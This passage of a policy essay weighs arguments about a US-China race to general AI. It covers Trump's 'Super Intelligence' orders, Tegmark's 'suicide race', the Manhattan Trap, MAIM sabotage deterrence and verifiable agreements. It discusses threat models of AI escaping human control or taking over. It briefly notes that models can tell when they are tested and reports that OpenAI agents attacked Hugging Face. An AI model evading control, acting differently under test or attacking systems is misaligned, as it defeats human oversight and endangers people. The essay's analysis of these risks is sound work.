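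Other official texts are broader still, or more practical. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump claims that leadership in AI will promote national security and dominance "across many domains", which could apply to any kind of AI. In June 2026 he signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. The accompanying fact sheet stresses that commanders remain accountable for how they use it. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to prioritize protecting national-security computer systems as AI becomes more advanced. It mentions "global AI dominance", but fixing a flaw makes a system just as safe even if the tool that found it was not the first of its kind.

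Republican politicians have put the case more strongly. *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said AI could create a superhero or a supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks called the race a moral one. Mast and Banks were speaking at an event on export controls. It would have helped to know how far ahead China would have to be, and in what kind of system, before the danger they described appeared.

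### One word for every kind of AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text and describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

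In the opening section, Trump describes what "today's frontier systems" can do and says that they increasingly represent a new era of superintelligence. But in the third section, he defines "Super Intelligence" the way federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". The law covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, so it includes spam filters. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition reflecting the abilities in the opening section. Those are the abilities of current frontier models, so even the new definition may not describe superintelligence in the technical sense.

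On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose job is to keep America in the lead and coordinate the government's work on AI. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He added that being second would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that being first would make those risks easier to address.

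The remark makes little sense under the order's definition, because nobody can still be first to build a system that makes predictions. If Clayton meant frontier models, his claim is reasonable and testable, since an intelligence agency that gets a code-breaking or bug-finding model some months before its rivals can use it to repair its own systems. If he meant superintelligence in Wang's sense, being first would mean owning something that Wang can't imagine anyone controlling, and the new risk would come from inside the country. Readers who agree with Clayton about frontier models could easily believe that they have also agreed to race to superintelligence.

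The force's planned work suggests that Clayton mostly meant existing AI and its near successors. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's members will study AI risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and the water supply, along with biosecurity. They will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, and they have 120 days to report to the president. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the aim is to confront threats to Americans without stifling innovation. This work is sensible, and little of it depends on America reaching general AI first.

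The name of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on the day of the order, has the same problem. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The promises concern how companies govern themselves and would be useful whether or not anyone was racing. The definition in Trump's order applies only to that order, so it doesn't settle what the companies meant by "super intelligence". Wang's posts show the confusion. He uses "superintelligence" in the technical sense in his essay, and a day later he praises Meta for signing the "SI Accords".

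Trump used the word again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, in a session chaired by Xi Jinping. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him as saying that "Americans invented SI". That is roughly true of artificial intelligence as a field, but nobody has invented superintelligence yet. He admitted that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". This is ordinary opposition to red tape if "SI" means tools like spam filters, but it is alarming if it means a machine that its makers might not be able to switch off. Trump boasted of American leadership in the passage but gave no military reason for it.

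Legislators could have the same problem. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that Wang was not using Trump's word for AI. It also quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants to ban "artificial superintelligence". If Congress adopted the order's current definition, a ban that used her wording could cover a missile-tracking program.

Foreign readers are also likely to misunderstand Washington's new word for AI, "superintelligence". *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an article from Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, correctly explains that the word doesn't mean machines have surpassed people. But it later describes 12 organizations that Washington put under export restrictions in March 2025 as having links to "advanced superintelligence", supercomputers or high-performance chips. Washington did not adopt the word for AI until 18 months later,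 but a reader in Hanoi or Beijing could reasonably conclude from the article that the Americans had been fighting over superintelligence since early 2025.

### An ally that wants a stake

Britain has made a more modest case. In January 2025 its government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted his recommendations. Clifford argued that Britain should have its own leading AI companies so that it can benefit economically and influence the values, safety and governance of future AI. He proposed a government unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI.

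Being first matters very little in Britain's plan for frontier models. A country of Britain's size can hardly expect to outbuild the United States or China, so it wants to avoid depending completely on whoever wins. This fits slightly awkwardly with the entente strategy, in which allies supply equipment and support and share the benefits of an American lead. An ally that was sure of its share would have less reason to fund its own companies. India, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, has a similar worry. The Daily Jagran describes India's access to the most powerful models as a challenge and says the government is building up its own computing capacity.

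### Who gains from the race story

Critics say the companies promote the race because they profit from it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because anyone who invokes it can put every other goal second. The institute argues that talk of imminent AGI keeps investors paying for datacenters, which strengthens the few companies that already own them. Transformer adds that the threat from China has helped companies win military contracts and resist regulation.

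Several of the companies and people making this case have a financial interest in it. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", has won Pentagon contracts worth up to 10 billion dollars, and Scale won a deal worth 249 million dollars in 2022. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and datacenters and reportedly manages over 1.5 billion dollars. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, was advising Palantir's chief executive.

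Each company also recommends a policy for beating China that suits its own business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and sells no chips, wants to keep chips from them. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants fewer hurdles for American open-weight models, which would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). They can't all be right, since America can't both sell China its best chips and withhold them. So even people who accept that there is a race need a further argument for any company's plan to win it.

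According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's listeners had to take his claim about China on trust or investigate it themselves, and if the official was right, trusting it would have been a mistake.

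Some of the other evidence is weaker. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* infers from how little Trump and Xi said about AI at their September summit that the threat may be a performance. But governments often avoid the subjects on which they most distrust each other. AI Now cites a survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That was a fair point in early 2025, but it needs checking against the large gains since then. AI Now's historical example is better. In the 1980s, partly from fear of Japan, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a military computing program that AI Now describes as an acknowledged failure. Fear of a rival can lead a government to fund a bad plan, although Japan was a serious competitor at the time.

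Advocates who stand to profit from the argument can still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe what they say and have legitimate concerns. Aschenbrenner's fund is as consistent with sincerity as with self-interest, because someone who truly expected a trillion-dollar build-out would naturally buy shares in power and chip companies. Skeptics can have interests too. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China benefits if Washington thinks general AI is far away. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip controls, though it criticizes the thinking behind those controls.

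Outsiders often can't check a company's claims about what China is secretly building or how dangerous the company's own unreleased model is. The charge of self-interest should count heavily against such claims, and the company's interest is a good reason to want a second source. Aschenbrenner's argument that faster research turns a short lead into a military advantage is hardly weakened by the charge, because anyone can examine the steps, whatever shares he owns.

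## The case that the race defeats its own purpose

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark expects a race to general AI to end with machines in charge of both the winning and losing countries, so it would hardly matter which finished first. The companies and officials who want America to be first mostly assume instead that the winner would end up better off than the loser.

### A race that both sides lose

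Tegmark thinks general AI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, because its predicted arrival has moved closer while control has proved harder than many researchers expected. He argues that if democracies scale up AI quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to get ahead. In his view, machines that are smarter than people and beyond anyone's control will take over by default, so whichever country builds them first loses along with its rival.

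The argument depends most on the claim that control will come too late. Tegmark points out that companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which may do little to change what the models would do if they were free to act. He expects general AI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and in 2024 he found research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling general AI. He says companies that claim to have a secret plan are lying, because a company that lost the race would want the winner to know how to control its machine. That accusation goes too far, since publishing a plan might also reveal how to build the AI. One reader posted a plan, and Tegmark replied that it contained no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk.

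He makes a stronger point when he notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that machines could take over. They only think it is less likely than he does.

Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race," in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. The two tables below show the difference, with America's payoff first in each cell and China's second. The arms-race numbers come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses them to describe how supporters of racing see the situation. The suicide-race numbers are illustrative.

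| Arms race | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| America races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

| Suicide race | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | −100, −100 |
| America races | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

In the arms race, America does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, racing never helps. If China races, America gets −100 whether or not it races too, so certainty that China was racing would give America a reason to stop China, by treaty or sabotage, but no reason to join in.

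The suicide-race table is exactly right only if general AI is certain to escape control no matter who builds it. Tegmark thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone will find a way to control it in time, which leaves some chance that someone will. The real situation is probably somewhere between the two tables, and people can disagree about how dangerous a race must be before it is no longer worth running.

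### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is. They grant the assumptions that make a race attractive and argue that the same assumptions make it extremely dangerous. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, care above all about survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. (They chose superintelligence because general AI might spread gradually and let rivals keep up.)

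An advantage in war is decisive only if it includes the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent, because otherwise the loser could still threaten to retaliate. But a government that understood this would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the datacenters and chip factories before the project was finished, since it would have no deterrent left afterwards.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and America has no need to race either. America might hide its project, but enormous datacenters are hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win and so see no need to attack, but that requires a very close race, which leaves nobody time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because America loses its lead if China can steal the work, and China has more reason to attack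 if it can't.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also fear war but give good reasons to doubt that a government would start one. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. That could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Still, a government might well take superintelligence seriously enough to fund it but not enough to attack a rival over it.

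If general AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its owner too if it stopped obeying. To gain such an advantage, it would have to improve too fast for rivals with their own AI to respond, which would leave its makers little time to develop new methods of control.

Even a system that obeyed its operators could be dangerous, because the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it could use it against their own country. A race would make this worse, since the work would go ahead quickly, in secret and without public input. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. Amodei's proposed limits on governments are an answer to this, but legislatures would have to adopt them before the system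 existed.

Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches these payoffs only if the column player's payoff is read first.) Each country therefore prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two.

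Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone so poorly because they assume that states mainly want security. If a country knows its rival is holding back, it gains little security by building superintelligence and still risks losing control of it. But Amodei also wants military superiority as a "stick" to draw other countries into the coalition. A government that valued such superiority enough could prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

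### When racing would pay

A simple formula shows what each side has to believe. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of arriving first by d, and lowers the chance of a rival's victory by the same amount. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by e. Let D be the cost of a rival's victory and C the cost of catastrophe, both relative to a safe win. Racing pays only when

d × D > e × C

If d = 0.3, D = 50 and C = 100, racing reduces the expected harm from a rival's victory by 0.3 × 50 = 15 and adds e × 100 in expected harm from catastrophe, so it does more harm than good once e exceeds 0.15. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. A government that thought a rival's victory as bad as catastrophe (D = 100) would favor racing as long as e stayed below 0.30, while one that set D at 10 would favor it only below 0.03. The two governments could agree on every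 technical forecast and still disagree about racing. Much of the dispute is about how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a catastrophe.

People disagreed in the same way about nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American project, later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Cold War hawks took the opposite view, "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks and two co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

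Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of how that might happen. The United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it goes ahead.

The formula treats the race as one decision against a rival who doesn't react, and it leaves out both war and the benefits of getting useful AI sooner. It also assumes that racing makes catastrophe more likely. Aschenbrenner thinks that a healthy lead would give America time to work on safety. If he is right, e could be negative and racing would be better on both counts. Rendall and colleagues reply that America would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, then either frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without intolerable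 consequences. They add that Washington would also have to want those rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let both countries choose whether to race or pause. Racing improves a country's odds, but they assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a country that raced wins. For two evenly matched countries, with everything going to the winner and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three results:

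- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race whatever the other does.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does.
- In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma.

When one country is ahead, the leader may pause out of fear while the laggard races to overtake it, which is what supporters of the entente worry about. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 percent is a rough estimate from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Roussel and colleagues show that a selfish government could rationally pause, but it will do so only if it believes that catastrophe is both likely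 and bad enough.

### How defense looks from the other side

The formula assumes that the rival doesn't react, but a security dilemma arises because it does. One country arms to protect itself, another sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less safe. Amodei presents the entente as a defense of democracy, but he has also publicly proposed "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". If Chinese officials published a plan to gain military superiority over the democracies, isolate them and wait for them to give in, few people in Washington would call it defensive.

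If China responds by racing harder, America's gain in the odds could shrink from 0.3 to, say, 0.05. With the other numbers unchanged, racing would no longer be worthwhile once e exceeded 0.025. And e would probably rise too, because both countries would be hurrying.

Rendall and colleagues think AI could make the dilemma worse than earlier weapons did. Inspectors can't count an AI system's abilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. They also warn that Americans who keep announcing a race could push China into one it has not yet joined.

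Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find such certainty implausible, partly because each country's actions influence the other's. This influence is at least a good reason for countries to avoid boasting about dominance.

The objection is weaker against parts of the entente strategy such as repairing the software of American power stations, which threatens nobody, than against cutting off China's chips, which openly aims to hold China back. The objection also depends on both sides mainly wanting to be safe. If the Chinese Communist Party wants dominance for its own sake, American restraint will not reassure it and may help it. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits might soften the threat, but the Party has little reason to accept the terms.

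### The tool AI strategy

Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI. Each government would set safety standards, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, with few rules for harmless products and strict ones for dangerous ones. Companies could sell any system that met the standards. Nobody could deploy general AI until its makers had shown that they could control it. The standards would cover development as well as sale because the possible harm is so great. Companies would have to prove their systems safe, which would give them a strong financial reason to work on control.

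Tegmark doesn't think this requires a treaty at the start. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants one of its own companies to build something that overthrows the government, he argues, so each should ban that out of self-interest. Regulators could then harmonize their rules, as they have for medicines, and the two powers could together press other countries to follow. In the meantime, everyone would have better medicine, safer cars and more productive factories. If general AI took another couple of decades, he thinks it would be worth the wait.

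He wants the proof of control in numbers. By his figures, regulators require a jet engine's risk of failure to be below one in a million per hour and a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below one in a million per year. The reactor figure can only be a calculation, because reactors have melted down far more often than that, including at Chernobyl and Fukushima. An equivalent number for general AI would be even less reliable. Engineers can run many identical engines until they break, but they can't safely give general AI repeated chances to take over the world, and current models can often tell when they are being tested.

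A strict standard might also forbid more than Tegmark suggests. One reader asked in 2024 whether o1-preview, OpenAI's new reasoning model, would count as tool AI. The question has become harder since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If regulators required firm proof of control, some frontier models already in use might fail. If they accepted weaker proof, a company could get general AI approved with the same sort of evidence. The strategy depends on where regulators set the standard, which Tegmark doesn't specify.

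### What supporters of racing can answer

The most obvious reply is that the rival may not stop. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* asked Tegmark what he would do if China were clearly determined to build general AI as fast as possible, and whether he would then support the entente. Tegmark repeated that both governments would ban uncontrollable AI out of self-interest once they understood the danger. This doesn't really answer the question, which was about a government that didn't understand the danger, or understood it and took the risk anyway. Another reader pointed out that a government could also set strict standards for consumer products while secretly building general AI for its army.

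A warning does not always lead to caution, either. One reader observed that some people would race to get a dangerous system into a laboratory first, so they could study it and decide how worried to be about their enemies' version. The more dangerous they thought it was, the harder they would race, unless they believed it would escape from the laboratory.

Still, a reckless rival gives America a reason to race only if America is more likely than the rival to keep control of general AI, or if the rival's dominance would be about as bad as losing control. Anthropic's evidence that Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests somewhat supports the idea that America would be the safer leader. But if nobody can control general AI, building a second one doesn't protect anyone from the first.

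Amodei's supporters can also argue that permanent authoritarian rule may be as bad as loss of control, which brings D close to C in the formula. A high value for D depends heavily on the rule being permanent. A dictatorship that lasted as long as the Soviet Union would be terrible, but people could recover from it, while one that AI made permanent might deprive every later generation of freedom.

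But people can only set up such a dictatorship if they keep control of AI. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that general AI under human control would lead to permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks people have a 90 percent chance of keeping control should put the overall risk of such a dictatorship at about 68 percent. Someone who gives them only a 20 percent chance should put it at 15 percent. Amodei and Tegmark might therefore agree about how likely dictatorship is if people keep control, and disagree only about how likely people are to keep it. Tegmark argues that even people who fear dictatorship more than loss of control should not build general AI without a convincing plan for controlling it. In his view, both powers could keep improving controllable systems while nuclear deterrence prevented either from conquering the other. That is persuasive if both refrain from building general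 AI, but it doesn't help if only one does.

Finally, tool AI may fall behind. Many military systems may fall somewhere between fully controllable and certain to escape control. An army that accepted agents that misbehaved once in a thousand missions might defeat one that waited for near-perfect agents, even if those mistakes killed some of its own soldiers. War would create strong pressure to lower the standard, and each small relaxation might look reasonable.

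Waiting could also become harder to enforce. One reader expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to make self-improving AI possible on home computers in about ten years. Governments would then have to watch private machines as well as large datacenters. If that forecast is roughly right, governments may not be able to keep general AI out of private hands for the "couple of decades" that Tegmark is willing to wait.

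## The case for deterrence or agreement

Tegmark has no good answer to a rival that keeps building general AI after everyone else has stopped. Supporters of deterrence would threaten to wreck the rival's project, while supporters of a verified agreement would have each side inspect the other's work. Both groups accept that a rival's AI could threaten a country's survival, but they don't think America has to build general AI first to prevent that.

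### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang had told Trump two months before the paper appeared that America must win the AI war. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a great power would have reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished. But they think that if every government expected such sabotage, none would attempt such a project. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

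To deter rivals, a state watches their AI projects, at first by spying and later, if it can get them, through inspections. It warns them which activities it would treat as a threat. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the state starts to disable the project, escalating in stages that each give the rival a chance to back down. It might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacenters, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

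In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier AI is currently easy to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the threat is to act beforehand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula that helps to explain why. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to launch and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and does damage D. The strike pays only if victory is worth more than

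V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I = 1 and D = 100, for example, victory must be worth more than 102 to justify a strike that works half the time, and more than 910 to justify one that works one time in ten. Reliable retaliation therefore makes a first strike a bad bet. But the paper assumes that the first country with general AI it can control would dominate the others completely, leaving them no way to retaliate. A threat would then have to take effect before the project succeeds, which requires much better information than retaliation does.

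### Seeing the line in time

Everyone would recognize a nuclear attack, as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out. An intelligence recursion is harder to recognize. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, and finds the lack of a clear line that rivals can monitor to be its main flaw. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for a moratorium on frontier AI.)

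A laboratory could use the same AI for ordinary programming one month and for AI research the next, so a rival would have little warning. Developers can't reliably predict what their own next model will do, and they often improve it considerably after training. Foreign spies would know even less. A country could also approach the line gradually. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI systems were already helping to build their successors, but there was no single day when an American company clearly crossed the line.

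Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think a threat can deter even if its threshold is vague. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example supports their point, but a blackout is impossible to miss, while a government could start a recursion in secret and hope that its rivals find out too late.

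MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters, which spies and satellites can see more easily. This would delay many useful systems, because the same datacenters serve hospitals and software companies.

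### What sabotage could achieve

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. Engineers who discover a spoiled training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

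Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may decide it has little to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push it toward less dangerous methods, make it spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences. But their answer mostly supports the claim that sabotage could slow a race, which is a weaker claim than the original paper made.

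Larger attacks might stop a project but would be far more dangerous. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that AI chips are still concentrated in relatively few places, and that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set AI development back by years. Threatening this might work, but carrying out the threat could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

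Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if companies protect their projects well against cyberattack, missiles will be the only way left to threaten them. MAIM therefore works best if datacenters stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want datacenters built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and protected by less than the highest level of cybersecurity. But if China can sabotage a laboratory, it can probably also steal from it, and a president would find the policy hard to defend after a theft.

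A country might also attack by mistake. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories for signs that it was time to attack. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets if an army relied on their models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, since spies and military hackers would make such plans anyway. But a president who has publicly promised to attack is under more pressure to do so when the evidence is ambiguous.

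Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expects this, will sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The inputs are guesses, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result. Still, a one-in-four chance is high enough to worry anyone planning to race.

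Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, make itself less vulnerable by dispersing and hardening datacenters and protecting power and water systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a similar plan, which they say aims neither to win the race nor to slow it.

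This reverses MAIM's advice about datacenters. Which advice is better depends largely on how fast superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many uneven steps, with no moment at which one country gains absolute power. If he is right, attacking a laboratory would be reckless and resilience would do more good. If AI that recursively improves itself could produce an overwhelming lead within months, a stronger power grid might not protect a country that had promised not to interfere.

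### What an agreement could check

The alternative to threats is a set of limits that each side can verify. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines what such limits might involve.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, proposes common standards in three areas. Developers would keep people in charge of AI systems. The five to ten most capable projects would meet a minimum level of security against theft and tampering. Companies would test whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and restrict the dangerous ones. He thinks Washington and Beijing could agree on these standards for the same reason that each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure. The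 standards wouldn't forbid general AI, though a stricter agreement along MIRI's lines would limit the chips available for building it.

Brundage's argument relies on frontier AI's need for enormous amounts of computing hardware, which is easier to find than software. Even so, inspectors could check some things much better than others.

| What inspectors want to know | How well they could check |
|---|---|
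| Where the advanced chips are | Fairly well, because few companies make them and large datacenters are conspicuous |
| Whether a site could support a very large training run | Fairly well, from its size and power use |
| Who controls the chips | Less well, because a country can operate a datacenter abroad |
| What the chips are doing | Poorly from outside; special hardware might eventually help |
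| How good the training methods are | Hardly at all from the hardware |

More efficient training methods, the last row in the table, weaken any fixed limit on computing power over time. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 12,500 in three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. If China makes more of its own chips, inspectors will also have to understand two kinds of hardware.

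Special hardware could in principle confirm that a datacenter was following the rules without revealing a company's secrets. But the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust the device. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls a computing system that every participating country trusts "an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge". Neither government would be likely to let the other's chips report on its datacenters.

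Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubt that traditional arms control can work, because the same AI often serves civilian and military purposes. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for example by requiring watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts. But an army has a good reason to disguise its best system as a civilian one.

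Sarah Kreps expects general AI to take 15 to 30 years, and she sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty than in the technology itself. She prefers fast, fairly open development so that governments don't misjudge each other. Brundage thinks speed causes the danger because competitors skip precautions. In 2025, he expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better than people by the end of 2027. Kreps's argument is a poor reason to be first, since she wants states to treat general AI as shared infrastructure. It also depends more on openness than on speed, because if governments could see each other's progress as well as she assumes, slow development would involve much less uncertainty too.

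### How officials might choose

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise that tested how people choose between racing and cooperating in a crisis. Participants advised the president. In the scenario, intelligence agencies first told them that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion program to reach general AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support.

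Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an "entente" with China. Amodei uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a coalition against China. Participants who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

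But they also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. The need for quick assessment is the exercise's most useful finding. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller makes the related point that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI as well as on what that AI can do.

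### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Such a channel could help each side find out whether a strange event was an attack or an accident, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds.

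Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An automatic missile defense that fired without an operator would violate the broader version but probably not the narrower one.

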